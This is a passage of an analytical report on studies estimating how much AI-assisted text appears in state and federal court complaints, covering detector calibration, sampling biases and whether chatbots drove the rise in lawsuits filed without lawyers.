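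The types of document also differ. Judges probably find most fake citations in briefs and motions, which argue from earlier decisions, while many complaints cite few cases or none. Complaints also contain standard material, such as descriptions of the parties and the court's jurisdiction, that dilutes any AI-written passages. If this makes AI-assisted complaints score lower than AI-assisted briefs, the estimates are again too low. But a chatbot might write complaints in a more uniform style than briefs, in which case the estimates would be too high. Researchers would need a set of complaints with known AI use to determine which is true.

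Most of PhantomDocket's AI filings also come from outside California, where local rules and drafting habits differ. KQED's *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* reports that Charlotin had documented nearly 90 cases in state and federal courts based in California since August 2024. Even if PhantomDocket included all of them, they would be a minority of its AI filings. This geographic difference is probably less serious than the one between briefs and complaints, since people across the country use the same few chatbots.

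The people in the database also may not be typical of those who file complaints. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who did not take part in the study, analyzed who had submitted the filings with fake citations. She reported for Stanford CIS that it was usually the plaintiff. Plaintiffs write complaints, so the database is a better match for complaints than it might have been. She counted solo practitioners separately and found only two cases involving government attorneys. Large firms and government offices file complaints too, and their AI-assisted writing may look different.

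The most worrying possibility for the 72% figure is that detectors respond to features of self-represented people's writing that don't come from AI. These people may write in a second language, copy from online templates, or repeat legal phrases in a way lawyers don't. If PhantomDocket contains many of their filings and the human baseline consists mostly of lawyers' work, ScoreMix could count filings as AI-assisted because no lawyer wrote them. The near-zero figure for 2022 might not reveal this error, because it covers all complaints. If self-represented people filed a tenth of them and the method wrongly counted 20% of those, the error would add only two percentage points to the county's total.

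This kind of error would have to be improbably large to explain the result, though, and a stable quirk in how self-represented people write can't produce a rise of 53 percentage points in two years. Suppose that nobody without a lawyer used AI in 2024, so that the entire 19% was false positives. If the false positive rate was the same in 2026 and the method missed nothing, the corrected share would be (0.72 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 65%.

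A change in how people write could account for some of the 72%. Someone who reads chatbot answers every day may start to use the same phrases, and someone who follows a chatbot's outline may write a complaint that resembles its prose. The effect was modest in the IDEALENS experiment, in which people wrote stories from AI-derived outlines, and it would have to be much stronger to account for most of the 72%. The researchers' conclusion that AI in the law "is a question of how, not whether" does not depend on the exact figure.

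A better test of the level would use complaints whose filers disclosed how they used AI. Some courts already require disclosure, as the local rule in the Texas voter fraud case did. These complaints would be a biased sample because they would leave out people who hide their AI use, but they would include careful users whose citations are all real. If ScoreMix, calibrated on PhantomDocket, identified only half of them as AI-assisted, the researchers would have direct evidence that their estimates are too low and some idea by how much.

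## MIT-USC's estimate of AI text in federal complaints

Shah and Levy's counts of lawsuits couldn't show that anyone had used AI. They acknowledged that a demographic shift, a change in legal-aid funding or some cultural moment could also have brought more people to court without lawyers. So they ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged 18% of the complaints from early 2026 and almost none from before 2023.

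### How the researchers chose the complaints

The complaints come from RECAP, an archive on the free legal website CourtListener. The federal courts keep their documents in a paid online system called PACER. When someone with the RECAP browser extension opens a document in PACER, the extension uploads a copy to the archive.

For each year, Shah and Levy picked a random day and then a random civil case from that day. They took the first document on the case's docket (the court's running list of events), which is nearly always the complaint. They kept it if its description included "complaint" or "petition", it did not come from a prisoner's case, and the PDF had at least 500 characters of text. They then removed the header that PACER stamps on each document, since no litigant wrote it, and ran the rest through Pangram.

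Shah and Levy's sample includes complaints filed with or without a lawyer, which they describe as "either pro se or represented". The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* correctly reports a random sample of federal complaints, but Georgetown Law, like Law360, wrongly calls them filings by self-represented litigants. The share among self-represented plaintiffs could be much higher than the 18% among all complaints, but Shah and Levy don't report how many of the 1,600 plaintiffs had lawyers, or how many of the flagged complaints came from each group.

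Shah and Levy counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram gave it a "strictly positive probability" of being AI-generated. Read literally, this is the loosest possible threshold, because any score above zero would count. It would still work if Pangram gives most human writing a score of exactly zero, as the results for older complaints suggest. A complaint with one AI-written section probably counts the same as one written entirely by a chatbot. Shah and Levy don't say which version of Pangram they used, how they extracted the text from the PDFs, or whether light AI assistance was enough for a flag. Any of these could change the result.

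### Results by year

The table gives the flagged share for each period. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which accounts for random variation in the sample of complaints.

| Year of filing | Complaints | Flagged | Flagged share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02%–0.7% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3%–3.6% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7%–7.0% |
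| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 7.0%–15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 13.3%–23.9% |

For 2026, the usual formula for the standard error of a share gives √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.3 points, in each direction, from roughly 13% to 23%. The table instead uses the Wilson formula, as Shah and Levy do in their chart, because it is more reliable for shares near zero. It moves the 2026 interval up slightly. Halving the margin of error would require a sample of about 800 complaints.

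Shah and Levy say that the share rises every year. The evidence for this is weakest in 2023, when Pangram flagged two complaints, after flagging one from earlier years. If those three flags had fallen at random among the 1,000 complaints from the whole period, there would be about a 10% chance of two or more landing in 2023. The evidence for the later increases is stronger. The estimated increase from 2024 to 2025 is 7 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 12. From 2025 to early 2026 it is 7.5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 14, so the share almost certainly rose, but it may have risen by much less or much more than the table suggests.

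The 18% figure for 2026 is based on complaints from only the first months of the year, while the 2025 figure is an average over twelve months in which the share was probably rising. The share for all of 2026 could well be higher than 18%.

### What one flag in 800 establishes

Hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write a complaint between 2019 and 2022, so the one complaint flagged from those years is almost certainly a false positive. One in 800 is a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and the upper end of the interval is about 0.7%. Even at 0.7%, only one or two of the 36 complaints flagged in early 2026 would be false positives. Nearly all of those 36 therefore contain AI-assisted text, unless human-written complaints have come to look much more like AI text since 2022.

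The older complaints can't be used to measure how often Pangram misses AI text, because they contained almost none. Shah and Levy cite *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2025), by Alex Imas and Brian Jabarian, which compared four detectors and found that Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI text. If Pangram did as well on complaints, the true prevalence in early 2026 would be almost the same as the flagged share. But it may miss more AI text in complaints, because people edit them, paste in standard paragraphs and mix AI text with their own.

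With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the correction formula turns a flagged share of 18% into a prevalence of about 26% if Pangram catches 70% of AI-assisted complaints, and about 36% if it catches half. Nobody has measured what share it catches in federal complaints, so the test supports a lower limit much better than an exact figure.

The false positive rate is also an average over a sample filed mostly by lawyers, so the rate for people without lawyers could be much higher. If only 40 of the 800 older complaints came from self-represented people, and Pangram wrongly flagged 5% of writing like theirs, there would still be about a 40% chance of it flagging no more than one of those 40. An error rate that high would hardly affect the 18% estimate, since 5% of a twentieth of the sample is a quarter of a percentage point. But it would matter in a study of self-represented complaints alone, which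 would need its own test on older complaints of that kind.

### How RECAP could skew the sample

The archive contains only documents that someone has contributed. According to Shah and Levy, the extension's users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, so complaints by self-represented people are underrepresented. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the flagged share is lower than it would be in a sample of all federal complaints.

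As a hypothetical example, suppose Pangram would flag 60% of self-represented complaints and 10% of lawyers' complaints. If self-represented people filed a fifth of all complaints, Pangram would flag 20% of all complaints. If they filed only a twentieth of the complaints in the archive, Pangram would flag 12.5% of the archive. The archive's mix of plaintiffs could therefore distort the estimate more than sampling error does.

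Shah and Levy mention that their prisoner filter never excluded a document, which suggests that the archive differs considerably from the courts' full caseload. About a third of new federal civil suits and appeals come from people without lawyers, and prisoners bring most of those, so a random sample of this size should have included well over a hundred prisoners' complaints. The archive may have very few of them, which would fit the idea that it lacks documents from people without lawyers. Or the filter may have failed to recognize them, in which case the sample includes some prisoners, who presumably have less access to chatbots than other plaintiffs.

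The text requirement may have removed more self-represented people. A scanned handwritten complaint is only an image unless software has converted it to text, so it could fall below the 500-character minimum. Excluding these complaints would leave fewer self-represented plaintiffs in the sample, and those remaining would have typed their complaints, some with a chatbot's help. These two effects would push the flagged share in opposite directions.

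The only reason Shah and Levy could think of for the archive to contain too many self-represented complaints from recent years was that chatbots might be telling users to upload documents or install the extension. They tried several popular AI tools and couldn't get any of them to do this. But curiosity about AI could also add too many of these complaints. If a journalist or researcher hears about a suspicious complaint and opens it on PACER, the extension will add it to the archive. Since 2023, people have had a reason to look for such complaints that they didn't have in 2019.

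People have had seven years to open a complaint from 2019, but may have had only weeks to open one from February 2026. The recent part of the archive could therefore also contain more cases that attracted attention immediately. It is hard to guess whether those cases involve more AI use than others.

The sampling method adds a smaller distortion. Because the researchers chose a day first, a case filed on a quiet day was more likely to be selected than one filed on a busy day. If the archive had 20 cases from a Sunday and 400 from the next day, each Sunday case would have been 20 times as likely to be selected as each Monday case. This would bias the estimate only if people who file on quiet days use AI more or less than others.

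The underrepresentation of self-represented people is probably the largest of these effects, so Shah and Levy have good reason to call their result a lower bound, though it isn't guaranteed to be one. None of these problems could easily make a flat trend look like a rise from 0.1% to 18%.

### Georgetown's criticism of Pangram

Georgetown Law published its response to the paper on 8 July 2026 and revised it the following week. It objects that Pangram is a proprietary "black-box algorithm" and that Shah and Levy rely for its accuracy on a single working paper that did not test legal text. It adds that detectors' accuracy on benchmarks often doesn't carry over to other subjects and that they are less accurate on documents that mix human and AI writing. It also cites the 2023 findings on non-native English speakers and paraphrased text.

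Georgetown Law doesn't mention the 800 older complaints, although they are the best available answer to several of these objections. They come from the same archive as the newer complaints and are the same kind of document. If legal boilerplate caused Pangram to flag human writing, Pangram should have flagged many complaints from 2019. Outsiders can measure a detector's false positive rate this way even if its inner workings are secret.

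Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* points out that the study behind the objection about non-native speakers did not test Pangram. But the older complaints don't rule out such a bias, because they may include too few from self-represented people, some of whom write in a second language, to reveal it. As in Santa Clara, though, a stable bias could hardly explain the rise in the flagged share.

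Overlooking paraphrased and mixed documents is a real problem for Pangram, but it would mean that more than 18% of the complaints contain AI-assisted text. Such false negatives are a reason to distrust the exact percentage, but they don't weaken the conclusion that AI text has become common in federal complaints. Georgetown Law presents them as a reason to distrust the paper, yet it seems to accept that conclusion when it remarks that "everyone is using AI to write everything."

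Pangram Labs' detector is a black box, which makes the estimate hard to replicate. The company can change the detector at any time, so researchers who repeat the test with a newer version may get different shares of AI text. Outsiders also can't check whether the company trained it on public court documents from before 2023. If it did, the false positive rate on those documents could be lower than on new human-written complaints.

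Shah and Levy do not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism. They could answer much of it by publishing the list of complaints, the version of Pangram they used and the scores, so that others could run different detectors on the same documents.

### A second federal estimate

*The New Pro Se* (May 2026), by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami School of Law, estimates AI use without a commercial detector. Cohen-Sasson used CourtListener to collect 12,842 complaints that self-represented litigants filed between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2025. The complaints are from civil rights and "other statutory" cases, two broad categories where self-representation had grown most. Together they make up about 37% of federal civil filings outside prisons.

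The method scores each complaint on three features of its prose:

- **Variation in sentence length.** AI text tends to have sentences of more similar length than human text.
- **AI-marker words.** Some words are disproportionately common in AI writing, so the measure counts how densely they occur.
- **Variety of vocabulary.** The program moves a window of, for example, 50 words through the text, calculates what fraction of the words in each window are different from one another, and averages the results. AI text is expected to score higher.

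Cohen-Sasson ranks the complaints on each feature, with higher ranks for more AI-like prose. He combines the three ranks into one score and flags complaints that score above 2.25. The paper calls the score an average, but the threshold makes sense if the score is a sum of three ranks that each run from 0 to 1. A complaint more AI-like than 75% of the others on every feature would then score 3 × 0.75, or 2.25.

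Some people wrote like chatbots before chatbots existed, so the method subtracts the flagged share of complaints filed before ChatGPT's release from the flagged share of later ones. The net rise is 9.8 percentage points for all complaints, 13.9 points for "non-form" complaints, which people write freely, and 4.3 points for those on a court's standard form. A form leaves less room for AI prose and dilutes it with printed text, so AI use would produce a smaller rise in form complaints.

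The choice of threshold affects the size of the rise but not its direction. For non-form complaints, the rise is 15.4 points at a threshold of 2.00 and 10.3 points at 2.50. The three features also appear together more often than they used to. If they were unrelated, about 1.6% of complaints would be in the top quarter on all three. Among non-form complaints, the share was 2.1% before ChatGPT and 8.3% afterwards. Some of that increase is due to each feature becoming more common, but Cohen-Sasson found that the overlap also grew from 1.33 to 2.60 times what chance would produce. One new influence on people's writing, such as a chatbot, would explain this better than three separate trends.

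This measure is much cruder than Pangram, and Cohen-Sasson calls it a proxy for visible AI-style drafting, not a detector. Subtracting the share flagged in older complaints removes false positives only if human writing hasn't changed, but the mix of people who sue without lawyers may have. The proportion of self-represented plaintiffs who got their filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, which suggests that more better-off people are representing themselves. If those people have larger vocabularies, some of the net rise could occur without any AI. Regional habits may also matter. Among recent non-form complaints, the flagged share ranged from 14.9% in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, to 33.3% in the Tenth. Without older figures for each circuit, it is unclear how much of that gap comes from AI.

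The method probably also misses many AI-assisted complaints. It will miss even a complaint written entirely by AI if the vocabulary or sentence lengths are ordinary. Under the correction formula, the net rise equals the share of complaints that are AI-assisted multiplied by the difference between the method's sensitivity and its false positive rate. If the method caught half of AI-assisted complaints and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a net rise of 13.9 points would mean that about 31% of non-form complaints were AI-assisted.

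The 13.9 points and Shah and Levy's 18% are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. Cohen-Sasson's figures are averages over nearly three years, from the end of 2022 to September 2025, and include the early months when few people used chatbots. Over 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 30 of 600 complaints, or 5%. The net rise of 9.8 points among complaints by self-represented plaintiffs is about twice that. A higher figure would be expected if people without lawyers use AI more, but the two methods differ too much for the size of the gap to mean much.

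Two different methods found AI-like text increasing in federal complaints after 2022. The findings are not fully independent, because both samples come from CourtListener and share its gaps. Shah and Levy say that a shortage of self-represented complaints makes it difficult to run their test on those cases alone. Such complaints are underrepresented in the archive, but they could start with the 12,842 in Cohen-Sasson's study. Running Pangram on a few hundred from before 2023 and a few hundred from 2025 would measure its false positive rate for people without lawyers and give a first estimate of how many of them file AI-assisted complaints in federal court.

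## The growth in federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer, and whether AI caused it

Detectors can show that people are using AI to write complaints, but not how many of those people would not have sued without it. Shah and Levy rely mainly on a count of lawsuits to address that question. Federal suits involving someone without a lawyer rose by about half between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, and researchers disagree about how much of the rise is due to AI.

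### How Shah and Levy count

Shah and Levy combine two sets of records. The first is a database of civil cases kept by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Each entry lists the case's district, dates and type of suit, and whether the plaintiff, the defendant or both lacked a lawyer. The second is an annual table, C-13, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (2025), which gives only totals for each district.

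Shah and Levy remove prisoners' cases and mass litigation from both. The C-13 table doesn't identify mass litigation, so for that table they exclude the Northern Florida district, which received 196,000 self-represented suits in fiscal 2020, over 1,400 times its usual number. The table below shows self-represented suits by non-prisoners, with and without that district.

| Fiscal year | All districts | Northern Florida | All other districts | Share of suits in other districts |
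|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | – | – | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 39,408 | 12,038 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 54,675 | 23,197 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,788 | 298 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Excluding Northern Florida, self-represented suits rose by 32% in fiscal 2025. They would appear to have fallen by 24% if that district were included. Including prisoners would also hide much of the growth, because they filed 48,183 self-represented cases that year, which was more than everyone else combined but only 4.5% more than in 2023.

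Excluding Northern Florida probably leaves other mass litigation in the C-13 figures. Outside that district, suits in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 13% in fiscal 2024, and Southern Florida and New Jersey accounted for more than four-fifths of the fall. Swings that large in single courts are unlikely to reflect ordinary lawsuits, and they distort the self-represented share. If represented suits had stayed at their 2023 level, the share in 2024 would have been 12.8% instead of 14.5%, so about half of that year's increase came from the fall in represented suits. The increase in fiscal 2025 is more reliable, because the self-represented share rose even though represented suits recovered by 11%.

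The self-represented share is higher throughout in the case database, where Shah and Levy can remove mass litigation case by case. It rose from 14.1% in fiscal 2022 to 19.9% in fiscal 2025, an increase of about the same size.

### How much self-represented suits added

By fiscal 2025, civil suits by non-prisoners were 31,170 above their pre-ChatGPT average. Self-represented suits accounted for 18,280 of the increase, or 59%. Shah and Levy describe suits filed with a lawyer as essentially flat, but these were also about 12,900, or roughly 7%, above their earlier average.

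The growth came from suits in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer. These averaged 19,705 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in fiscal 2025. Suits in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

The latest count is 29,323 suits for 2026 "as of May," which eDiscovery Today relayed without explaining what period it covers. If it covers October through May, the annual pace is about 44,000, 6% above fiscal 2025. If the underlying records stop at the end of March, the pace is about 58,600, 41% above fiscal 2025. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* reports that all federal civil filings that month were 27.9% higher than a year earlier. That points to continued growth, but the total also includes suits filed by lawyers. The interim tables that U.S. Courts lists for 2026 do not include C-13, so fiscal 2025 is the last year with a full official count.

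### A second count

*The New Pro Se* uses the same Federal Judicial Center database as Shah and Levy, so it tests their method more than the records. In it, Or Cohen-Sasson counted only self-represented plaintiffs, and only in cases that began in federal court. Their share rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it, and reached 22.30% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the share was already rising, so Cohen-Sasson also fitted an interrupted time series. In its standard form, this model is:

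**share = a + b × t + c × after + d × (quarters since ChatGPT)**

Here t counts quarters from the start of the data, "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and the last term is zero before the release. The slope b is any existing trend, c is an immediate jump, and d is a change in the trend. The estimated jump was 1.09 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The trend changed by an estimated 0.729 points per quarter, and adjusting for the pandemic barely altered that estimate. By the end of fiscal 2025, the share was about eight points above the old trend.

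That gradual acceleration is consistent with more people learning to use chatbots, but also with any other cause that built up over three years, such as household debt.

In another of Cohen-Sasson's models, which adjusts for the district and the type of case, the odds that a plaintiff is self-represented are 36% higher after ChatGPT's release. The unadjusted shares imply a 60% increase in the odds. A 36% increase would raise the share from 11.33% to only about 14.8%, so changes in where people sued, and over what, seem to account for a good part of the rise. But the adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect, if AI changed the mix of cases by bringing more civil rights suits to court.

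### The argument for AI

Shah and Levy argue that self-representation was stable for two decades, rose after ChatGPT appeared, and rose most in cases where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. They also say that the rise reached nearly every state and that AI-generated text appeared in complaints over the same period.

The paper doesn't claim to have identified a causal effect, because everyone with an internet connection got access to each new model at once. With no courts unaffected by AI, each court can be compared only with its own past. But the paper's conclusion describes the increase as "technology-driven", and Shah told Law360 that the results are "overwhelmingly only really consistent with" a general-purpose technology. Georgetown Law objects that the paper goes further than its data can support. That is a fair criticism of those two statements, but not of the introduction's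 caveat about causation.

### Two decades of stability

In *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court*, Gough and Taylor Poppe examined filings from 1999 onwards and found no dramatic rise in the rate of lawsuits filed without a lawyer. Shah and Levy add that the rate stayed stable even through the Great Recession.

Critics dispute this. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's own data as showing that self-represented suits increased 42% between 2008 and 2012, and that their share of the docket rose from 10% to 14%. Jason Tashea of the NCSC, using the courts' administrative figures, told Law360 that the increase was much smaller, nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. An increase of 13% to 42% on the average of 23,210 suits would be between 3,000 and 9,700 extra suits a year. A downturn that brought as many people to court as the Great Recession might therefore explain between a sixth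 and a half of the 18,280 extra suits.

There are some signs of financial hardship. Household debt was $18.8 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Georgetown Law, and U.S. Courts reports that nonbusiness bankruptcy petitions rose 11% in fiscal 2025. But the number of self-represented defendants in federal courts fell, which doesn't fit well with Georgetown Law's explanation that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer.

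Hardship could still lead people to sue, such as workers who were dismissed or homeowners fighting a lender. But fee waivers became less common among self-represented plaintiffs. If the waiver rates that Cohen-Sasson found apply to all the plaintiffs in his count, the number of suits filed per quarter rose by about 31% for plaintiffs with a waiver and about 72% for those without one. In that case, most of the growth came from people who paid the fee.

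### The timing of the rise

Georgetown Law also argues that the upward trend began in 2021, before ChatGPT. In the case database, the self-represented share did rise from 12.5% in fiscal 2021 to 14.1% in fiscal 2022, but it had also been 14.1% in fiscal 2019, so the rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. Cohen-Sasson's figures support the objection a little more. The share rose from a long-run average of 11.33% to 13.06% in the last four quarters before ChatGPT's release, then to 19.59% in the last four quarters of the data, so about a fifth of the total rise came before ChatGPT.

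AI probably caused little of the increase in fiscal 2023 either. There were 4,160 more self-represented suits than the old average, but the number of other suits had also risen, so the self-represented share did not change. Pangram flagged only two of 200 complaints from calendar 2023. Measured from fiscal 2023 instead of the old average, the unexplained increase by fiscal 2025 would be 14,120 suits rather than 18,280.

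Most of that came in fiscal 2025, when self-represented suits rose by 10,012. Georgetown Law suggests that the Trump administration's retreat from enforcement left people to bring their own cases. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. A court attorney in Minnesota reported a 50% rise in filings from non-prisoners starting around March 2025. Official tables also show a rise in self-represented suits in Minnesota, from 314 in fiscal 2024 to 443 in fiscal 2025. The policy change could have contributed to the growth in fiscal 2025, particularly in civil rights and consumer cases, but it came too late to explain the increase in fiscal 2024.

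Vermont accounts for a fifth of the 2024 increase, with self-represented suits there rising from 305 in fiscal 2023 to 1,122 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new suits were by immigrants asking a judge to make U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services decide their pending applications, which had sometimes waited two years or more. Online groups shared instructions for suing in Vermont's federal court, which is small and handles cases quickly. Shah and Levy reproduce one guide whose author had Microsoft Copilot draft the petition, then paid a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review it. AI made these suits easier to bring, but the immigrants would have had no reason to sue without the delays.

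Prisoners are a rough comparison group because they presumably have much less access to chatbots. Self-represented cases filed by prisoners rose by 4.5% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, while those filed by everyone else rose by 52%. This difference is consistent with AI causing the growth, but prisoners also avoid many of the economic and consumer problems that might lead other people to sue, so those problems could also explain it.

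### The types of lawsuit

Shah and Levy divide 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" according to how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT. The simple group includes civil rights (51% self-represented), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex group includes insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). After 2022, the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group but barely changed in the complex group. The pattern was the same when they moved the dividing line.

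Shah and Levy classify about 63% of the simple cases, and none of the complex ones, as types for which the federal courts publish a standard complaint form for people without lawyers. They take this as a sign that a chatbot can do more of the necessary work in simple cases, where a clear account of the facts may be enough to get started. A patent suit, for example, also needs expert testimony and long exchanges of evidence. But the courts also publish forms for Social Security appeals and wage claims, most of which are in the complex group, so the contrast is less sharp than 63% versus none.

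Part of the contrast is arithmetic. If self-represented suits grew by half in every category and represented suits stayed the same, the self-represented share would rise by nine percentage points in a category where it started at 30%, but by just over two where it started at 5%. Equal percentage growth in every category would therefore look like a rise concentrated in simple cases.

The changes in *The New Pro Se* are more uneven than this arithmetic would produce:

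| Type of case | Change in self-represented plaintiffs' share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Other statutory | +8.28 |
| Civil rights | +7.44 |
| Real property | +7.23 |
| Torts | +5.23 |
| Tax | +4.67 |
| Contract | +3.28 |
| Labor | +0.61 |
| Intellectual property | +0.14 |
| Social Security | −2.31 |
| Immigration | −3.73 |

If the share for "other statutory" cases had grown by half, it would have risen from 11.23% to about 16%, but it reached 19.51%. The share for intellectual property cases barely rose, though growth of half would have added about two percentage points.

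Georgetown Law suggests that financial hardship could also explain why self-representation rose mainly in simple cases, since people with patents and securities tend to be well off and can afford lawyers. The fall in Social Security cases is evidence against this, because people appealing a refusal of disability benefits are rarely rich. That evidence isn't decisive, though, because lawyers often take those cases for a share of the unpaid benefits, so a claimant short of money can still hire a lawyer.

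A smaller complication is that Shah and Levy's simple group includes immigration detainees' petitions for release. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, by Nature of Suit and District* puts these petitions with prisoners' cases and lists 2,305 of them among cases involving the federal government in fiscal 2025. Even if people without lawyers filed all of them, they would be a small part of the growth.

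### The spread across the country

In all but six states, people filed more federal lawsuits without a lawyer in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Filings were below their earlier peaks in 14 of the 94 federal district courts.

The rise may be even broader, because the apparent decline in Arizona, one of the clearest exceptions, may be an error in the case database. Shah and Levy's district figures, which come from that database, show Arizona 31% below a peak of 183 suits, which would mean about 127 in fiscal 2025. The official C-13 table lists 621 for that year, up from 444 in fiscal 2023.

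The rise is too widespread for a new self-help center or a change in one court's rules to be the main cause. Its breadth is much less useful for telling whether AI, household debt or federal policy caused it, because all three affect the whole country.

### Lawyers' fees

Higher legal fees could also lead more people to represent themselves. Shah and Levy's economic model shows why this effect is hard to distinguish from that of AI. Let p be the price of a lawyer and V the value of having one to a particular litigant, including the effort saved. Litigants represent themselves when V is less than p. If F(x) is the fraction of litigants for whom V is below x, the self-represented share is F(p).

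AI makes it easier to do without a lawyer, which lowers V by some amount a. People now represent themselves when V − a is less than p, or in other words when V is less than p + a. The share therefore rises by:

**F(p + a) − F(p)**

An equivalent increase in lawyers' fees would raise the share of suits filed without a lawyer by the same amount as easier self-representation. But easier self-representation also gives some people a new reason to sue, which higher fees don't. Since total filings rose, higher fees can't be the whole explanation.

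Some people may still have dropped their lawyers because of fees or AI. Cohen-Sasson found that represented suits fell by about 1,000 per quarter after ChatGPT's release, while self-represented ones rose by about 2,270. If the entire fall came from people filing without a lawyer instead, switching would explain 45% of the increase. The share could be lower, because represented "other statutory" suits began falling before ChatGPT. It could also be higher if lawyers replaced the clients they lost.

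### Who the new filers are

A few people file lawsuit after lawsuit, and AI could let them file more. Shah and Levy checked for this by matching plaintiffs' last names and found that the effect was small compared with that of new filers. They have not published the analysis, and common last names make such matching unreliable.

*The New Pro Se* reports that among free-form complaints written after ChatGPT's release, 79.4% of those with AI-like prose came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2% of the rest. "First-time" means that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, which covers only two types of case and begins in fiscal 2018, so some of these people must have sued before. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because AI-like complaints are more common in later years, when repeat filers have had more time to appear in the sample.

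The comparison is good evidence that AI-like drafting is not mainly a habit of serial litigants, but it doesn't show that the first-time filers would not have sued without AI. The AI-like complaints came slightly more often from people with female names, 19.7% against 15.0%, but the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

### Comparing the extra suits with the flagged complaints

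If AI-written complaints account for the 18,280 extra suits in fiscal 2025, there should be at least 18,280 such complaints. Shah and Levy don't separately report the share of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints that were flagged, so their sample gives only a rough range for the number of AI-written complaints.

Pangram flagged 10.5% of all sampled complaints from 2025. If the same percentage held for the 41,490 self-represented suits, it would flag about 4,400 as containing AI-assisted text, equal to roughly a quarter of the increase. Cohen-Sasson's measure gives a similar number, about 4,100, if its net rise of 9.8 percentage points in AI-like complaints is applied to the same suits. That rise, however, is an average over nearly three years and two types of case.

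For AI-written complaints to account for the whole increase, they would have to make up 44% of self-represented suits, or 34% if the increase is measured from fiscal 2023. The 44% figure is compatible with Pangram flagging 10.5% of all sampled complaints. Self-represented suits were 16.8% of the total, so 44% of them would be 7.4% of all suits. Lawyers' complaints would supply the other 3.1 percentage points if Pangram flagged just under 4% of them. The sample covers calendar 2025, and the share for the fiscal year, which began three months earlier, was probably somewhat lower. In that case fewer of the flagged complaints would be from lawyers, but the scenario would still be possible. In Santa Clara's state court, Stanford estimated the AI share of self-represented complaints at 19% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, so 44% is not unreasonable for 2025.

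If the true flagged share was closer to 10%, about 14,000 of the extra suits had no AI text that Pangram could recognize. Pangram may have missed AI text in some of these, particularly if people reworked their drafts or paid someone to, as the Vermont guide's author did. For missed text to explain all 14,000, Pangram would have to catch only a quarter of AI-assisted complaints, far below the 66% it caught in scanned mathematical prose. Other plaintiffs may have asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then written the complaint themselves. The rest would have sued because of debt, delays at government agencies or weaker federal enforcement.

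Even if the two numbers matched exactly, that would not prove that AI caused the increase. If 79% of the 23,210 self-represented suits in an ordinary year included AI text, there would be about 18,280 AI-assisted complaints without any additional lawsuits. Cohen-Sasson proposes surveying and interviewing litigants about how they use AI. Asking them how they learned they had a claim, and what they would have done without a chatbot, would help more than a better detector in determining whether AI caused the increase.

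## Why the state and federal shares differ, and whether they can be combined

The Stanford team estimated that more than a third of Santa Clara's 2026 complaints contain AI-assisted text, nearly double the 18% that Shah and Levy's detector flagged among federal complaints from early 2026. The table compares how the two teams reached these figures. Its last column covers Shah and Levy's separate count of lawsuits, which did not use a detector.

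| | State complaints (Stanford) | Federal complaints (MIT-USC) | Federal lawsuit counts (MIT-USC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Four county courts, including Santa Clara and San Francisco | Federal districts nationwide, as far as the RECAP archive covers them | Federal districts nationwide |
| Period | Before ChatGPT to 2026 | 2019 to early 2026 | Fiscal 2005 to 2025 |
| Population | Complaints | 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year | More than 4.5 million cases |
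| Filers | Lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, with separate rates for each in Santa Clara | Both, with one combined rate | Both, counted separately |
| Case types left out | Debt collection | Prisoners' cases | Prisoners' cases and mass litigation |
| Detector | More than one; the team tested Pangram and EditLens | Pangram | None |
| Calibration | ScoreMix, based on filings with fake citations and filings from before ChatGPT | A false positive check on 800 complaints from 2019–2022 | None needed |
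| Statistic | Estimated prevalence | Flagged share | Number and share of self-represented suits |
| Latest result | More than a third (Santa Clara) | 18% | 16.8% |
| Not measured | Additional lawsuits; AI use in debt cases | Additional lawsuits; AI text that Pangram missed | Additional lawsuits; AI use |

The Stanford figure estimates the prevalence of AI-assisted text, allowing for text that a detector misses. The federal figure is the share that a detector flagged, without correction, so it would probably be lower even if AI-assisted text were equally common in both sets of complaints.

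### Who files the AI-assisted complaints in Santa Clara

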